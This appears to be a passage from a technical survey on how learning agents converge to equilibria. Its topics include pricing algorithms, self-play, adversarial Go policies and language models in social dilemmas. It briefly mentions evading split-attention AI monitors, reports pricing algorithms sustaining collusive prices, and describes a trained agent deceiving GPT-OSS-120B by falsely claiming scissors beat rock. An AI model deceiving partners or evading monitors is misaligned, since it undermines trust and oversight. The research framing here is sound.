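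Whether small disturbances grow or decay depends on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix showing how each agent's rate of change responds to each agent's position. Since no agent corrects its own drift, the diagonal of this matrix is zero, and the eigenvalues sum to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, as a stable equilibrium would require. Under the replicator equation, small disturbances in the server game typically spiral outwards, growing by about 28% per unit of time. In the inspection game, the eigenvalues are about ±0.77i, with no real part, so play circles.

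Hart and Mas-Colell point out that reaching an equilibrium is more demanding than being at one. If each agent knows its own payoffs and the others' strategies, and best responds, play is at an equilibrium. An uncoupled rule uses the same information, but that information is not enough to reach one.

Their other example shows that even a strict equilibrium can be unstable when agents choose from a continuous range. Two agents each pick a point in a disc. Near the centre, each wants to be in the same direction as the other but twice as far out. The only equilibrium is strict and has both at the centre. But if one agent moves out slightly, the other wants to move out twice as far, and any uncoupled rule that works in similar games is unstable here. A designer who relies on strictness should check whether agents choose from a short list or set something continuous, such as a price.

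Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that agents can get around the theorem by experimenting at random and remembering the last two periods. Such agents can reach an equilibrium in fixed actions whenever one exists. Under one such rule, an agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the two periods and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks at random.

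For any fine between 0 and 1 in the two-agent fine game, this search takes ten rounds on average and is equally likely to end at all-Safe or all-Unsafe. It becomes very slow in larger groups. With 20 agents and two actions each, everyone keeps choosing at random until all 20 repeat their last action by chance, which happens about once in a million rounds.

*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) mentions other search rules that work even when agents cannot see one another's actions. It also cites Yakov Babichenko's finding that, in almost all games with equilibria in fixed actions, such agents can get close to one but cannot be sure of reaching it exactly.

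### Rules that know every payoff

Agents from a single developer might know one another's payoffs, so uncoupledness may be the wrong assumption for them. Full knowledge removes one obstacle but not all of them. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that some games defeat every continuous rule that is deterministic and has no memory, however much the agents know. Their proof uses this game, which Kohlberg and Mertens had studied earlier:

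| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six pairs of fixed actions are equilibria: (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1), with the row action first. Each pair differs from the next in only one agent's action, and that agent is indifferent between the two, so every mixture of the two pairs is also an equilibrium. The last pair connects to the first in the same way, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

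Because a loop has a hole in the middle and the space of all strategy pairs has none, pulling the whole space onto the loop would require tearing it. A continuous rule cannot do that, so some starting points must end up elsewhere. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, a topological tool that tracks such holes.

The loop exists only because the payoffs contain exact ties, which almost all games lack. The theorem also uses a strict definition of convergence, which requires that play can linger or cycle only at the equilibria, even when tiny errors are allowed. For games without ties, Milionis and colleagues give a simple rule that meets this definition, in which play moves straight toward one equilibrium chosen in advance and slows as the agents' possible gains shrink.

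Ties matter less if agents only need to reach an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. Milionis and colleagues extend their result to these equilibria for amounts up to about 0.09, with payoffs between 0 and 1. This version still holds after small changes to the payoffs, so it applies to more than a few exceptional games. But it requires that play be able to settle at every approximate equilibrium, which is more than most designers would ask. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) finds a related obstacle for equilibria in which agents cannot gain from small changes in strategy but might gain from larger ones.

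A rule that moves agents straight toward an equilibrium is hardly a learning rule, since the agents must already know where the equilibrium is. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* makes this objection precise by proving that computing one step of such a rule is about as hard as computing the equilibrium itself. The step's direction defines a line that contains the equilibrium, and a fast algorithm can find any equilibrium on a given line. Computing an equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. If agents could quickly compute a step from any position, P would equal PPAD, which most researchers doubt.

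The paper proves similar results for other rules. One rule divides the space of strategies into regions and sends play towards an equilibrium in each. If its steps were quick to compute, NP would equal RP, so fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. Another result covers any rule with a measure of progress that always improves until play reaches equilibrium. If both the steps and the measure were quick to compute, PPAD would equal its subclass CLS, which is also thought unlikely.

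The claim that quick steps alone would imply P = PPAD is still a conjecture. A rule with quick steps might need exponentially many of them, so the known hardness of finding equilibria does not rule out such a rule. The paper also shows that a standard type of proof, which only queries the rule at chosen points, is unlikely to settle the question.

None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof verified by the proof checker Lean, as Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) posted a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis remain correct as conditional statements, but they are no longer evidence that a problem is hard. One of these, by Mark Braverman,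 Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein, concerned the time needed to find an approximate equilibrium with close to the highest total payoff.

### Why strict equilibria attract learning agents

A designer only needs agents to reach a safe state in one particular game, so they need not reach equilibrium in every game. In games with finitely many actions, strict equilibria are the natural candidates for that state because they attract a large family of no-regret algorithms called regularised learning. These algorithms, of which exponential weights is the best known, turn running scores for each action into probabilities, with a penalty that stops an agent from jumping straight to the highest-scoring action. The scores can be based on estimated payoffs.

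Under such rules, a single state is stable and attracting if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. Boone and Mertikopoulos credit earlier researchers with versions of this equivalence and prove a more general one.

In the fine game, for example, with a fine of 0.3 and a Safe partner, each round adds 0.3 more to the score for Safe than to the score for Unsafe. The gap grows without limit, so the probability of Unsafe goes to zero. Errors in the estimated payoffs tend to cancel out while the gap keeps widening. Boone and Mertikopoulos's proof generalises this argument. Near a strict equilibrium, every deviation lowers the player's payoff, so the scores of the other actions fall steadily further behind. At a mixed equilibrium, the actions in use earn the same payoff, and nothing restores the right gap between their scores after a disturbance.

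How fast an agent gives up an action depends on how it converts scores into probabilities. The table shows this for an agent that starts at even odds and whose partner always plays Safe, with a fine of 0.3 and a constant step size of 1.

| Method | Chance of Unsafe after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Projection (the valid probabilities closest to the scores) | 0, from round 4 onwards | 0 |
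| Exponential weights | 4.7% | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Tsallis method (a square-root penalty) | 15% | 0.4% |

These numbers follow the general rates that Boone and Mertikopoulos prove. Projection methods finish in a finite number of steps, exponential weights converges geometrically, and the error of the Tsallis method falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of rounds. Shrinking the steps over time slows all three. To push the chance of Unsafe below 1%, exponential weights takes 16 rounds with constant steps, but about 2.5 million if the step in round n is 1/n. Agents can keep their steps constant near a strict equilibrium because they still converge there despite noise. They also converge when they see only the payoffs of the actions they take.

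The equivalence is consistent with Hawk-Dove. Agents in a single population that copy one another settle at an even split between Hawk and Dove, but two agents that learn separately move away from that split. One becomes a Hawk and the other a Dove, which is a strict equilibrium.

An equilibrium in fixed actions need not attract play if it depends on a tie, as all-Safe does when there is no fine. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* finds the same weakness in congestion games. Theorists had constructed equilibria to show that the standard bounds on total cost cannot be improved. These equilibria require agents to be exactly indifferent between actions, and agents that adjust gradually towards higher payoffs move away from them.

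### Sets closed under better replies

When a game has no strict equilibrium, learning can still confine agents to a limited set of actions. Suppose each agent has a list of permitted actions. The lists are closed under better replies if, whenever all agents are keeping to their lists, any agent that switches to an unlisted action does strictly worse than before. Boone and Mertikopoulos prove that, under regularised learning, such lists are stable and attract nearby play, and that no other lists have this property. A strict equilibrium is the special case in which each list contains one action.

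Suppose the agent in the inspection game can also sabotage the inspector's records. If sabotage always gives the agent a payoff of −5, it is worse than both checking and skipping, whatever the inspector does. The list of actions without sabotage is then closed. The players may keep cycling between the remaining actions, but once play is close to the list, sabotage dies out.

Suppose an agent loses only 2 by sabotaging, 1 by checking, and 4 by being caught skipping. Sabotage is still always worse than checking, but it is better than being caught skipping, so the list is no longer closed. An agent that mostly skips and faces heavy inspection may turn to sabotage for a while before it learns to check. To keep agents away from the most dangerous action, a designer should make it worse for them than anything else they might be doing, including a lesser violation that gets caught.

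Every game has at least one closed list, but sometimes the smallest one contains every action, so the theorem doesn't rule out any of them. The theorem also doesn't predict how agents will divide their time among the listed actions.

### Mixed equilibria that agents can approach

Some mixed equilibria are easier to approach than others. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) calls a mixed equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues near it have no real part across a range of ways agents might pursue higher payoffs, including learning at different speeds. To a first approximation, disturbances then neither grow nor shrink.

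The inspection game meets this condition. More inspections make skipping less attractive, while more skipping makes inspections more attractive, and these opposite responses produce rotation at any learning speed. In the fine game, each agent's move towards Safe makes Safe more attractive to the other, so a small joint move reinforces itself and the mixed equilibrium is unstable.

So and Ma prove that if the condition holds throughout a region around a mixed equilibrium, then the equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal within some neighbourhood. This means that no joint change would benefit every agent, once one removes from each agent's payoff the part that its own choice cannot affect. In the inspection game, what remains is

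- for the agent: −4(r − 1/5)(q − 1/4);
- for the inspector: 5(r − 1/5)(q − 1/4).

Whenever one of these is positive, the other is negative. In the fine game, if the two agents play Safe with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the remaining payoff for each is (p₁ − 1 + f)(p₂ − 1 + f), so both gain by moving in the same direction.

This form of efficiency is weaker than it sounds, because the part it removes can be large. If the agent skipped 10% of its checks and the inspector never inspected, the agent would get −0.9 and the inspector −0.5, which are both better than the −1 each gets at the equilibrium.

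Agents can settle close to a uniformly stable equilibrium by smoothing their choices. In So and Ma's model, each agent moves its strategy a fraction η of the way towards a softened best response each round. In the standard version, the softened response gives each action a probability proportional to e^(payoff/β). A larger β makes choices more random, which damps the cycle but also shifts the point where play settles. The table applies this to the inspection game.

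| β | Skipping | Inspections | Limit on η for convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 44% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 29% | 3% |
| Exact equilibrium | 20% | 25% | |

Greater accuracy requires much smaller steps. According to So and Ma, the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T with the best tuning, which is slower than convergence to a strict equilibrium. If a mixed equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some smoothed rules cannot settle near it, no matter how small the steps are.

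The index, a number attached to each equilibrium, gives a quicker but cruder test. For symmetric two-player games without special ties, first add a constant to make all payoffs positive. The index of an equilibrium that uses k actions is then

(−1)^(k−1) × (sign of the determinant of the payoff table for those actions).

Du proves that every equilibrium with index +1 is learnable, meaning asymptotically stable under at least one payoff-improving rule. Demichelis and Ritzberger had already proved that every learnable equilibrium has index +1. In the fine game with a fine of 0.3, adding 1 to every payoff gives a payoff matrix with determinant 3 × 1.7 − 1 × 2.7 = 2.4. Because this determinant is positive and the mixed equilibrium uses two actions, its index is −1. All-Safe and all-Unsafe each have index +1.

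The indices of a game's equilibria always sum to 1, so equilibria with index +1 outnumber the others by exactly one. The test therefore removes roughly half of the equilibria.

Although an index of −1 is a good reason to dismiss an equilibrium, an index of +1 is a poor reason to rely on one. Du gives a game in which two agents get 2 each if they choose the same one of three actions and 1 each otherwise. Mixing all three equally has index +1, yet no payoff-improving rule makes it stable. The game is an exception to the theorem only because some of its payoffs are tied. A slight change in payoffs would make the mixture learnable, but possibly only under a rule designed for that purpose.

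The main exception to the instability of mixed equilibria occurs when agents anticipate changes in their payoffs. A higher-order rule lets an agent store more than its current strategy, for example an estimate of how its payoffs are changing. If both sides of the inspection game respond to accurate projections of their payoffs half a time unit ahead, small disturbances shrink by about 23% per unit of time instead of circling forever. Optimistic learning algorithms use a similar idea by counting the latest payoff twice and subtracting the one before it.

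Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied games made up of pairwise interactions. They proved that any isolated equilibrium in which every agent uses all its actions attracts nearby play under some higher-order uncoupled rule. The same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extended this to finite games in general, under a regularity condition, and to agents that observe only the payoffs they receive.

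But no single rule of this kind works in every game. In the server game, projecting payoffs two time units ahead stabilises the equilibrium when the payoff for a mismatch is 1, but not when it is 0.4. Toonsi and Shamma proved in an earlier paper that each rule in the class they study fails to stabilise the equilibrium in some rescaled version of this game. Noise can also make anticipatory methods fail. Boone and Mertikopoulos report that it prevents optimistic algorithms from converging to mixed equilibria.

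Anticipation is also unlikely to keep agents at the threshold in the fine game. A higher-order gradient rule can stabilise the mixed equilibrium of a two-action coordination game only if the rule is internally unstable, which means its stored quantities can grow without bound even when payoffs are constant. Toonsi and Shamma consider such a rule unsuitable as a model of learning. Ordinary learners in the fine game are therefore likely to leave the threshold and move toward all-Safe or all-Unsafe.

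### How large the basin is

A strict equilibrium attracts nearby play, but its basin of attraction can be tiny. In the fine game, all-Safe is strict whether the fine is 0.1 or 0.6, so the equivalence theorem gives the same result for both. But a large population converges to all-Safe only if the share playing Safe starts above 90% when the fine is 0.1, or above 40% when it is 0.6.

When two agents learn separately, the outcome depends on both of their starting points. Under the replicator equation, which approximates exponential weights with small steps, the boundary of the basin is a curve through the mixed equilibrium. On this curve, one agent starts above 1 − f and the other below it, and both have the same value of

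(1 − f) ln p + f ln(1 − p),

where p is an agent's starting probability of being Safe.

| | Fine of 0.1 | Fine of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| If one agent starts 99% Safe, the other must start above | 67% | 0.1% |
| Share of all starting pairs that lead to all-Safe | about 3% | about 65% |
| Fall in the odds of Unsafe per round near all-Safe, with a step size of 1 | 10% | 45% |

The larger fine therefore makes all-Safe easier to reach and faster to approach. At the smaller fine, a very safe agent can still lead a moderately safe partner to all-Safe, but almost all other pairs end at all-Unsafe.

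The boundary also depends on the learning rule. Under gradient ascent, where agents change their probabilities in proportion to the difference in payoffs, the boundary is a straight line. The pair reaches all-Safe if their starting probabilities of playing Safe average more than 1 − f. At a fine of 0.1, an agent that starts 99% Safe now needs a partner that starts above 81%, instead of 67%. To find the basin for two separate learners, a designer must therefore know how they learn as well as their payoffs, whereas the payoffs were enough for a single population with two behaviours.

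Under either rule, two agents that start at even odds reach all-Safe only if the fine exceeds 0.5, which is also where Safe becomes risk dominant.

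## What trained agents converge to in experiments

The theorems about strict equilibria describe idealised learning rules close to an equilibrium. Experiments can start agents far from one and use the algorithms that developers run. Agents trained by reward often end at strict equilibria, as the theorems predict, but some settle in states that are not Nash equilibria.

### Gradient learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

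*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents that each play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against all the others. Cooperating costs an agent 0.5 and gives its partner 1. A strategy consists of two probabilities: reciprocity p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and forgiveness q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. Both stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which leaves a small chance of mistakes. At each step, every agent moves p and q in the direction that raises its average payoff fastest, and its learning rate determines how far it moves.

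When all the agents had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting and earned almost nothing. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the agents approached generous tit-for-tat, which in this game means always returning cooperation and forgiving half of all defections. These agents earned close to 0.5 per round, almost as much as under full cooperation.

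Too much forgiveness would invite exploitation. Take a partner that always returns cooperation and forgives a share q of defections. An agent that always cooperates with it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per round, and one that always defects earns q, so defecting pays better once q is above 0.5. More generally, cooperating pays only if the partner's response to it is strong enough:

(partner's p − partner's q) > cost/benefit.

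Every strategy earns the same against generous tit-for-tat, so it is a Nash equilibrium, but not a strict one. It is also not locally stable. If all the agents become slightly more forgiving, each gains by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with equal learning rates never returns to generous tit-for-tat after such a change. Always defecting, by contrast, is a strict equilibrium among these strategies.

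Different learning rates help mainly early in training. At first every agent gains by defecting, so reciprocity and forgiveness both fall. Fast learners soon defect almost all the time, while slow learners have hardly changed. An agent surrounded by defectors rarely sees cooperation, so its reciprocity barely affects its payoff and only its forgiveness keeps falling. Slow learners therefore lose their forgiveness but keep their reciprocity, which later gives cooperation the higher payoff. After this stage the spread in rates matters much less. When Wolfe and Plotkin switched the agents to a low shared rate once forgiveness had collapsed, the population still returned to cooperation.

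At this stage, almost nobody cooperates in either population, and the pressure on reciprocity to change is about a thousand times weaker over most of its range than the pressure on forgiveness. A developer could easily conclude that both populations have settled on defection, although one is moving towards cooperation. The agents in that population did not all reach maximum reciprocity until step 5,800. Another slow phase followed, in which forgiveness still varied widely. As average forgiveness approached 0.5, a few agents began to exploit the rest, the others became less forgiving, and the swings gradually died down. The population still seemed to be moving slowly towards generous tit-for-tat when the run ended at step 25,000.

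Wolfe and Plotkin also pushed random parts of each kind of population away from generous tit-for-tat, 500 times each. All the agents regained full reciprocity every time when their learning rates differed, but none ever did when the rates were equal. A test of local stability would have rejected generous tit-for-tat, even though agents with different learning rates reliably return to it. But a developer could remove those differences, and with them the recovery, by retraining every copy on the same schedule. Small random errors in learning can replace the differences in a population, though two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection. The model also leaves out strategies that depend on an agent's own last move, such as win-stay, lose-shift.

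### Pricing algorithms

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of pricing algorithms by Q-learning. Each algorithm kept a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation, usually chose the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tried others. Each acted as a simulated seller choosing among 15 prices, and could see both sellers' prices from the previous period. The equilibrium price for a single period was about 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.93.

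The pricing algorithms settled on prices well above 1.47, the one-shot Nash equilibrium price. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting.

Other economists suspected that prices stayed high because of faulty exploration, in which algorithms stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fall to the competitive level when algorithms that maximize only current profit also update their estimates for prices they did not charge. Hansen and colleagues found high prices among algorithms that cannot punish deviations. By contrast, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning algorithm that learned to punish a deviation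 for one period and then forgive, which makes high prices worth maintaining.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in Calvano's market, froze their strategies and tested them. Prices were about two thirds of the way from the equilibrium price to the joint-profit price. The original result held up, since undercutting for one period and then returning to the old strategy lost money in 92% of pairs. But other tests did not fit the punishment explanation:

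- Forcing one seller to raise its price set off the same price cut by its rival in 960 pairs.
- Facing a seller programmed to keep prices high until undercut and then punish forever, 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four periods.
- In 89% of pairs, every possible combination of last prices led back to the same price or cycle of prices. The return to high prices would therefore follow any disturbance.
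- The best possible plan of deviation against the partner's frozen strategy raised an algorithm's profit by 17.5% on average.

The gains from deviating are too large for these pairs to be at a Nash equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest they are closer to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent is right about what happens in actual play but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. High prices last because the algorithms have stopped trying alternatives. In five further pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing, the average gain from deviating was lower but still 10.4%.

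This does not rule out learned punishment in other set-ups, but it means that a price cut after a rival undercuts is weak evidence of punishment. The results also depend on the algorithm. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tests proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that adjusts an agent's action probabilities in small steps. PPO agents achieve more than 80% of the possible profit gain in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival does.

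High prices also depended on which algorithms were paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched algorithms from different training runs, prices fell to a level only 13% of the way from the equilibrium price to the joint-profit price. Calvano and colleagues had rematched algorithms that were still learning, and these partly recovered their profits over tens of thousands of periods. Safe behaviour could be just as specific to a pair. Two agents that reliably check their shared work after training together may stop when either gets a new partner, so developers should also test agents with partners they have not encountered before.

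### Self-play in zero-sum games

Developers often train an agent for a competitive game by having it play copies of itself. The usual measure of success in a two-player zero-sum game is exploitability, the average payoff of the best possible opponent when it plays each side half the time. An exploitability of zero means the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Simple self-play can fail badly by this measure. *GARIP* (2026) shows that in rock-paper-scissors, agents that follow the payoff gradient spiral away from the equilibrium indefinitely. Many researchers therefore believed that games with hidden information needed specialised algorithms.

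In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared seven algorithms on five games over 7,000 training runs. The games included versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. PPO and two similar general-purpose methods did at least as well as the four specialised ones. The size of the entropy bonus, a reward for randomising, made a large difference. The best weights were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01.

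The resulting agents are still exploitable. Rudolph and colleagues estimated that agents trained with magnetic mirror descent, one of the general-purpose methods, had an exploitability of about 0.14 in one hidden version of tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in a hidden version of the board game Hex. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an exploitability of 0.20 means that a well-trained opponent wins 60% of its games against the agent. Solvers that work through the whole game tree reach about 0.001 in both games, but they are impractical for much larger ones.

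A fixed entropy bonus, like smoothed choices in the inspection game, leads agents toward a quantal response equilibrium, in which worse actions keep some probability. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to converge only to this kind of equilibrium, whereas the R-NaD method provably reaches a Nash equilibrium. Yet R-NaD usually did worse in Rudolph's experiments, which stopped after 10 million steps. A guarantee of eventual convergence may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent performs after limited training.

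A bonus for unpredictable play that treats all actions equally can also backfire when most of them are bad. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier et al., 2026) trained agents on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player had to cross a grid to make its move and forfeited if it failed. With a strong bonus, the agent spent much of its training forfeiting. As the bonus faded, the agent settled close to a single move, which an opponent could easily beat. Pulling the agent towards a running average of its past parameters avoided this and lowered exploitability in most of the games tested. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) removed a source of noise from the learning signal, which reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives.

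An AI monitor that must split its attention between two channels would be easy to evade if training left it watching almost only one.

### Losing strategies against superhuman Go programs

An agent can be very strong on average and still be easy to exploit. KataGo, an open-source Go program trained mainly by self-play, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat a frozen copy of it. The most effective ones lead KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then capture the group because KataGo misjudges the danger to it. One of the researchers learned this strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

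Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practising positions from the attack.** KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the program learned to beat the original attacker. A new attacker then won 91% of games with a different trick, using 6% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program beat nearly all earlier attackers. A new one won 81% of games, with less than 5% of the program's training compute.
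- **A different type of neural network.** A program built on a vision transformer fell to the same kind of attack, so the original network design was not the cause.

The 91% and 81% figures are for programs that examined 512 positions per move. More search helped, but even when the final defender examined 65,536 positions per move, the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem, because an opponent with the same weaknesses rarely exposes them. The pricing algorithms also responded poorly to situations they seldom met in training. In both cases, researchers found the weakness by freezing the agent and searching for the opponent that does best against it. A developer could test a safety monitor in the same way. The results on defences date from 2024, so newer programs may be harder to beat.

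### Reward-trained language models in social dilemmas

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) reports experiments that trained several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items. The basic training method was a multi-agent version of GRPO, which plays the same game several times and reinforces choices that earned more than average. Every model trained this way became greedy in every game, so any cooperative habits it had learned from human text did not survive the training.

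In one game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent has a hidden rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages and then each claim some coins. If the claims total more than ten, the agents get coins in proportion to their claims.

Training led the models to tell the truth about their hands but still claim all the coins. When both claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 in half the rounds and 5 in the other half, or 27.5 on average. If the agent that values the coins less in each round claimed nothing, the other would get coins worth 100, and each would average 50. Claiming everything is a strict equilibrium of a single round, because an agent that claims less against a partner that claims everything gets fewer coins.

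### Learning that accounts for the other agent

Ordinary training treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Opponent-aware methods take into account that the partner also responds. Piche and colleagues adapted one of these, Advantage Alignment, which earlier researchers had developed for small neural networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Leaving out discounting, the method reinforces an action in proportion to

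own advantage + β × (partner's advantage) × (sum of own past advantages),

where β sets the weight of the added term. Suppose β is 0.5 and an action costs the agent 1 but gives its partner 2. If the agent's past advantages add up to 3, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training makes the action more likely. If they add up to −3, the total is −4, and training makes it less likely. The agent learns to help its partner when things have gone well and to stop when they have gone badly, which resembles tit-for-tat.

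The table shows the average payoff to each row's agent in Trust-and-Split. The cooperators are models trained to maximise the two agents' total reward.

| | Against Advantage Alignment | Against cooperators | Against greedy agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |
| Cooperators | 37.1 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Greedy agents | 30.0 | 50.6 | 27.5 |

Among these three, Advantage Alignment is the strict best reply to itself. It even resists the drift towards unconditional cooperation that undermines tit-for-tat, because it partly exploits cooperators. Greed is also a strict best reply to itself, so there are two strict equilibria, as in the fine game. In a population containing only these two types, Advantage Alignment earns more than greed once its share exceeds

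(27.5 − 26.2) / [(27.5 − 26.2) + (41.6 − 30.0)] ≈ 10%.

The averages hide large differences between training runs, so this threshold is rough.

Because three strategies are also a small sample of possible deviations, Piche and colleagues trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. These new agents learned to cooperate with it. When the researchers ran the same test against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model with its reasoning set to low, the new agent learned to exploit that model, sometimes by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock.

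Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended with greedy behavior, and all three attempts with a model from another family, Olmo, broke down into malformed output. Training also requires the partner's rewards, which a developer can access when it trains both agents but would rarely have for a competitor's agent.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without this access. They trained small sequence models, which predict the next item from everything so far, on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. It didn't know which it faced, so it had to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt.

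An opponent can extort an agent that adapts in this way by making cooperation the agent's best response while keeping most of the gains. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthens the effect. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents returned to mutual defection.

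Training against varied opponents does not always prevent greedy behavior. Piche and colleagues trained language models against a store of their own earlier versions, without the Advantage Alignment term, and every run ended with greedy agents. The fixed strategies in Weis's experiment may work better because they reward an agent for adapting, but that experiment did not use language models.

The cooperation that Weis and colleagues found is also not an exact Nash equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, an agent gains by defecting in that round, and every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round. But defecting only at the end adds little to an agent's total payoff over 100 rounds, so the agents may be close to an equilibrium.

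| Agents | Game | Outcome | Closest solution concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient learners with equal rates | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Always defect | Strict equilibrium |
| Gradient learners with different rates | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Generous tit-for-tat | Nash equilibrium with ties, not locally stable |
| Q-learning pairs | Price competition | High prices, mostly lost with new partners | Self-confirming equilibrium |
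| Self-play with an entropy bonus | Small games with hidden information | Low but positive exploitability | Approximate Nash or quantal response equilibrium |
| KataGo, with defences | Go | Superhuman play, but new attackers often win | None: far from a Nash equilibrium |
| Language models, ordinary reward training | Three social dilemmas | Greed | Strict equilibrium of a single round |
| Language models, Advantage Alignment | Three social dilemmas | Reciprocity in most runs | Approximate Nash equilibrium, against the deviations tested |
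| Sequence models with varied opponents | 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation | At best an approximate Nash equilibrium |

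## What language-model agents converge to

Deployed language models usually keep fixed weights, unlike the reward-trained models that became greedy in Trust-and-Split. A population of them can still change through switching, copying and habits that agents pick up from one another. Researchers have simulated switching and copying, and a simple model shows how habits could spread. Kang's theorem concerns another possibility, that agents reach an equilibrium by reasoning about their partners.

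### Selection among strategies that models write

In most simulations, researchers first measure how much each type of agent earns against every other type. They then choose a rule by which types with higher payoffs become more common, and calculate where the population ends up.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and turn them into code. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model received three kinds of prompt: a direct request, a request disguised as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and a direct request followed by an instruction to criticise and improve the answer. This gave 12 combinations of model and prompt.

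For each combination, simulated populations of 12 agents evolved until all had the same attitude. Agents with higher payoffs tended to leave more copies. The table summarises 500 runs per combination and starting mix. "Noise" means each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

| Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents at the start | Noise | Runs ending all-aggressive | Expected if payoffs made no difference | Combinations with all-aggressive as the most common ending |
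|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | No | 2–27% | 33% | 0 of 12 |
| 4, 4, 4 | Yes | 14–40% | 33% | 3 of 12 |
| 8, 2, 2 | No | 12–65% | 67% | 7 of 12 |
| 8, 2, 2 | Yes | 52–77% | 67% | 12 of 12 |

When each type of agent started in equal numbers and moves had no noise, the most common ending was all-cooperative in 10 of the 12 combinations and all-neutral in the other two. Noise made aggressive endings more common in every combination, though all-cooperative remained the most common ending in seven. When aggressive agents started as the majority and moves were noisy, they usually took over, but only about as often as chance would predict.

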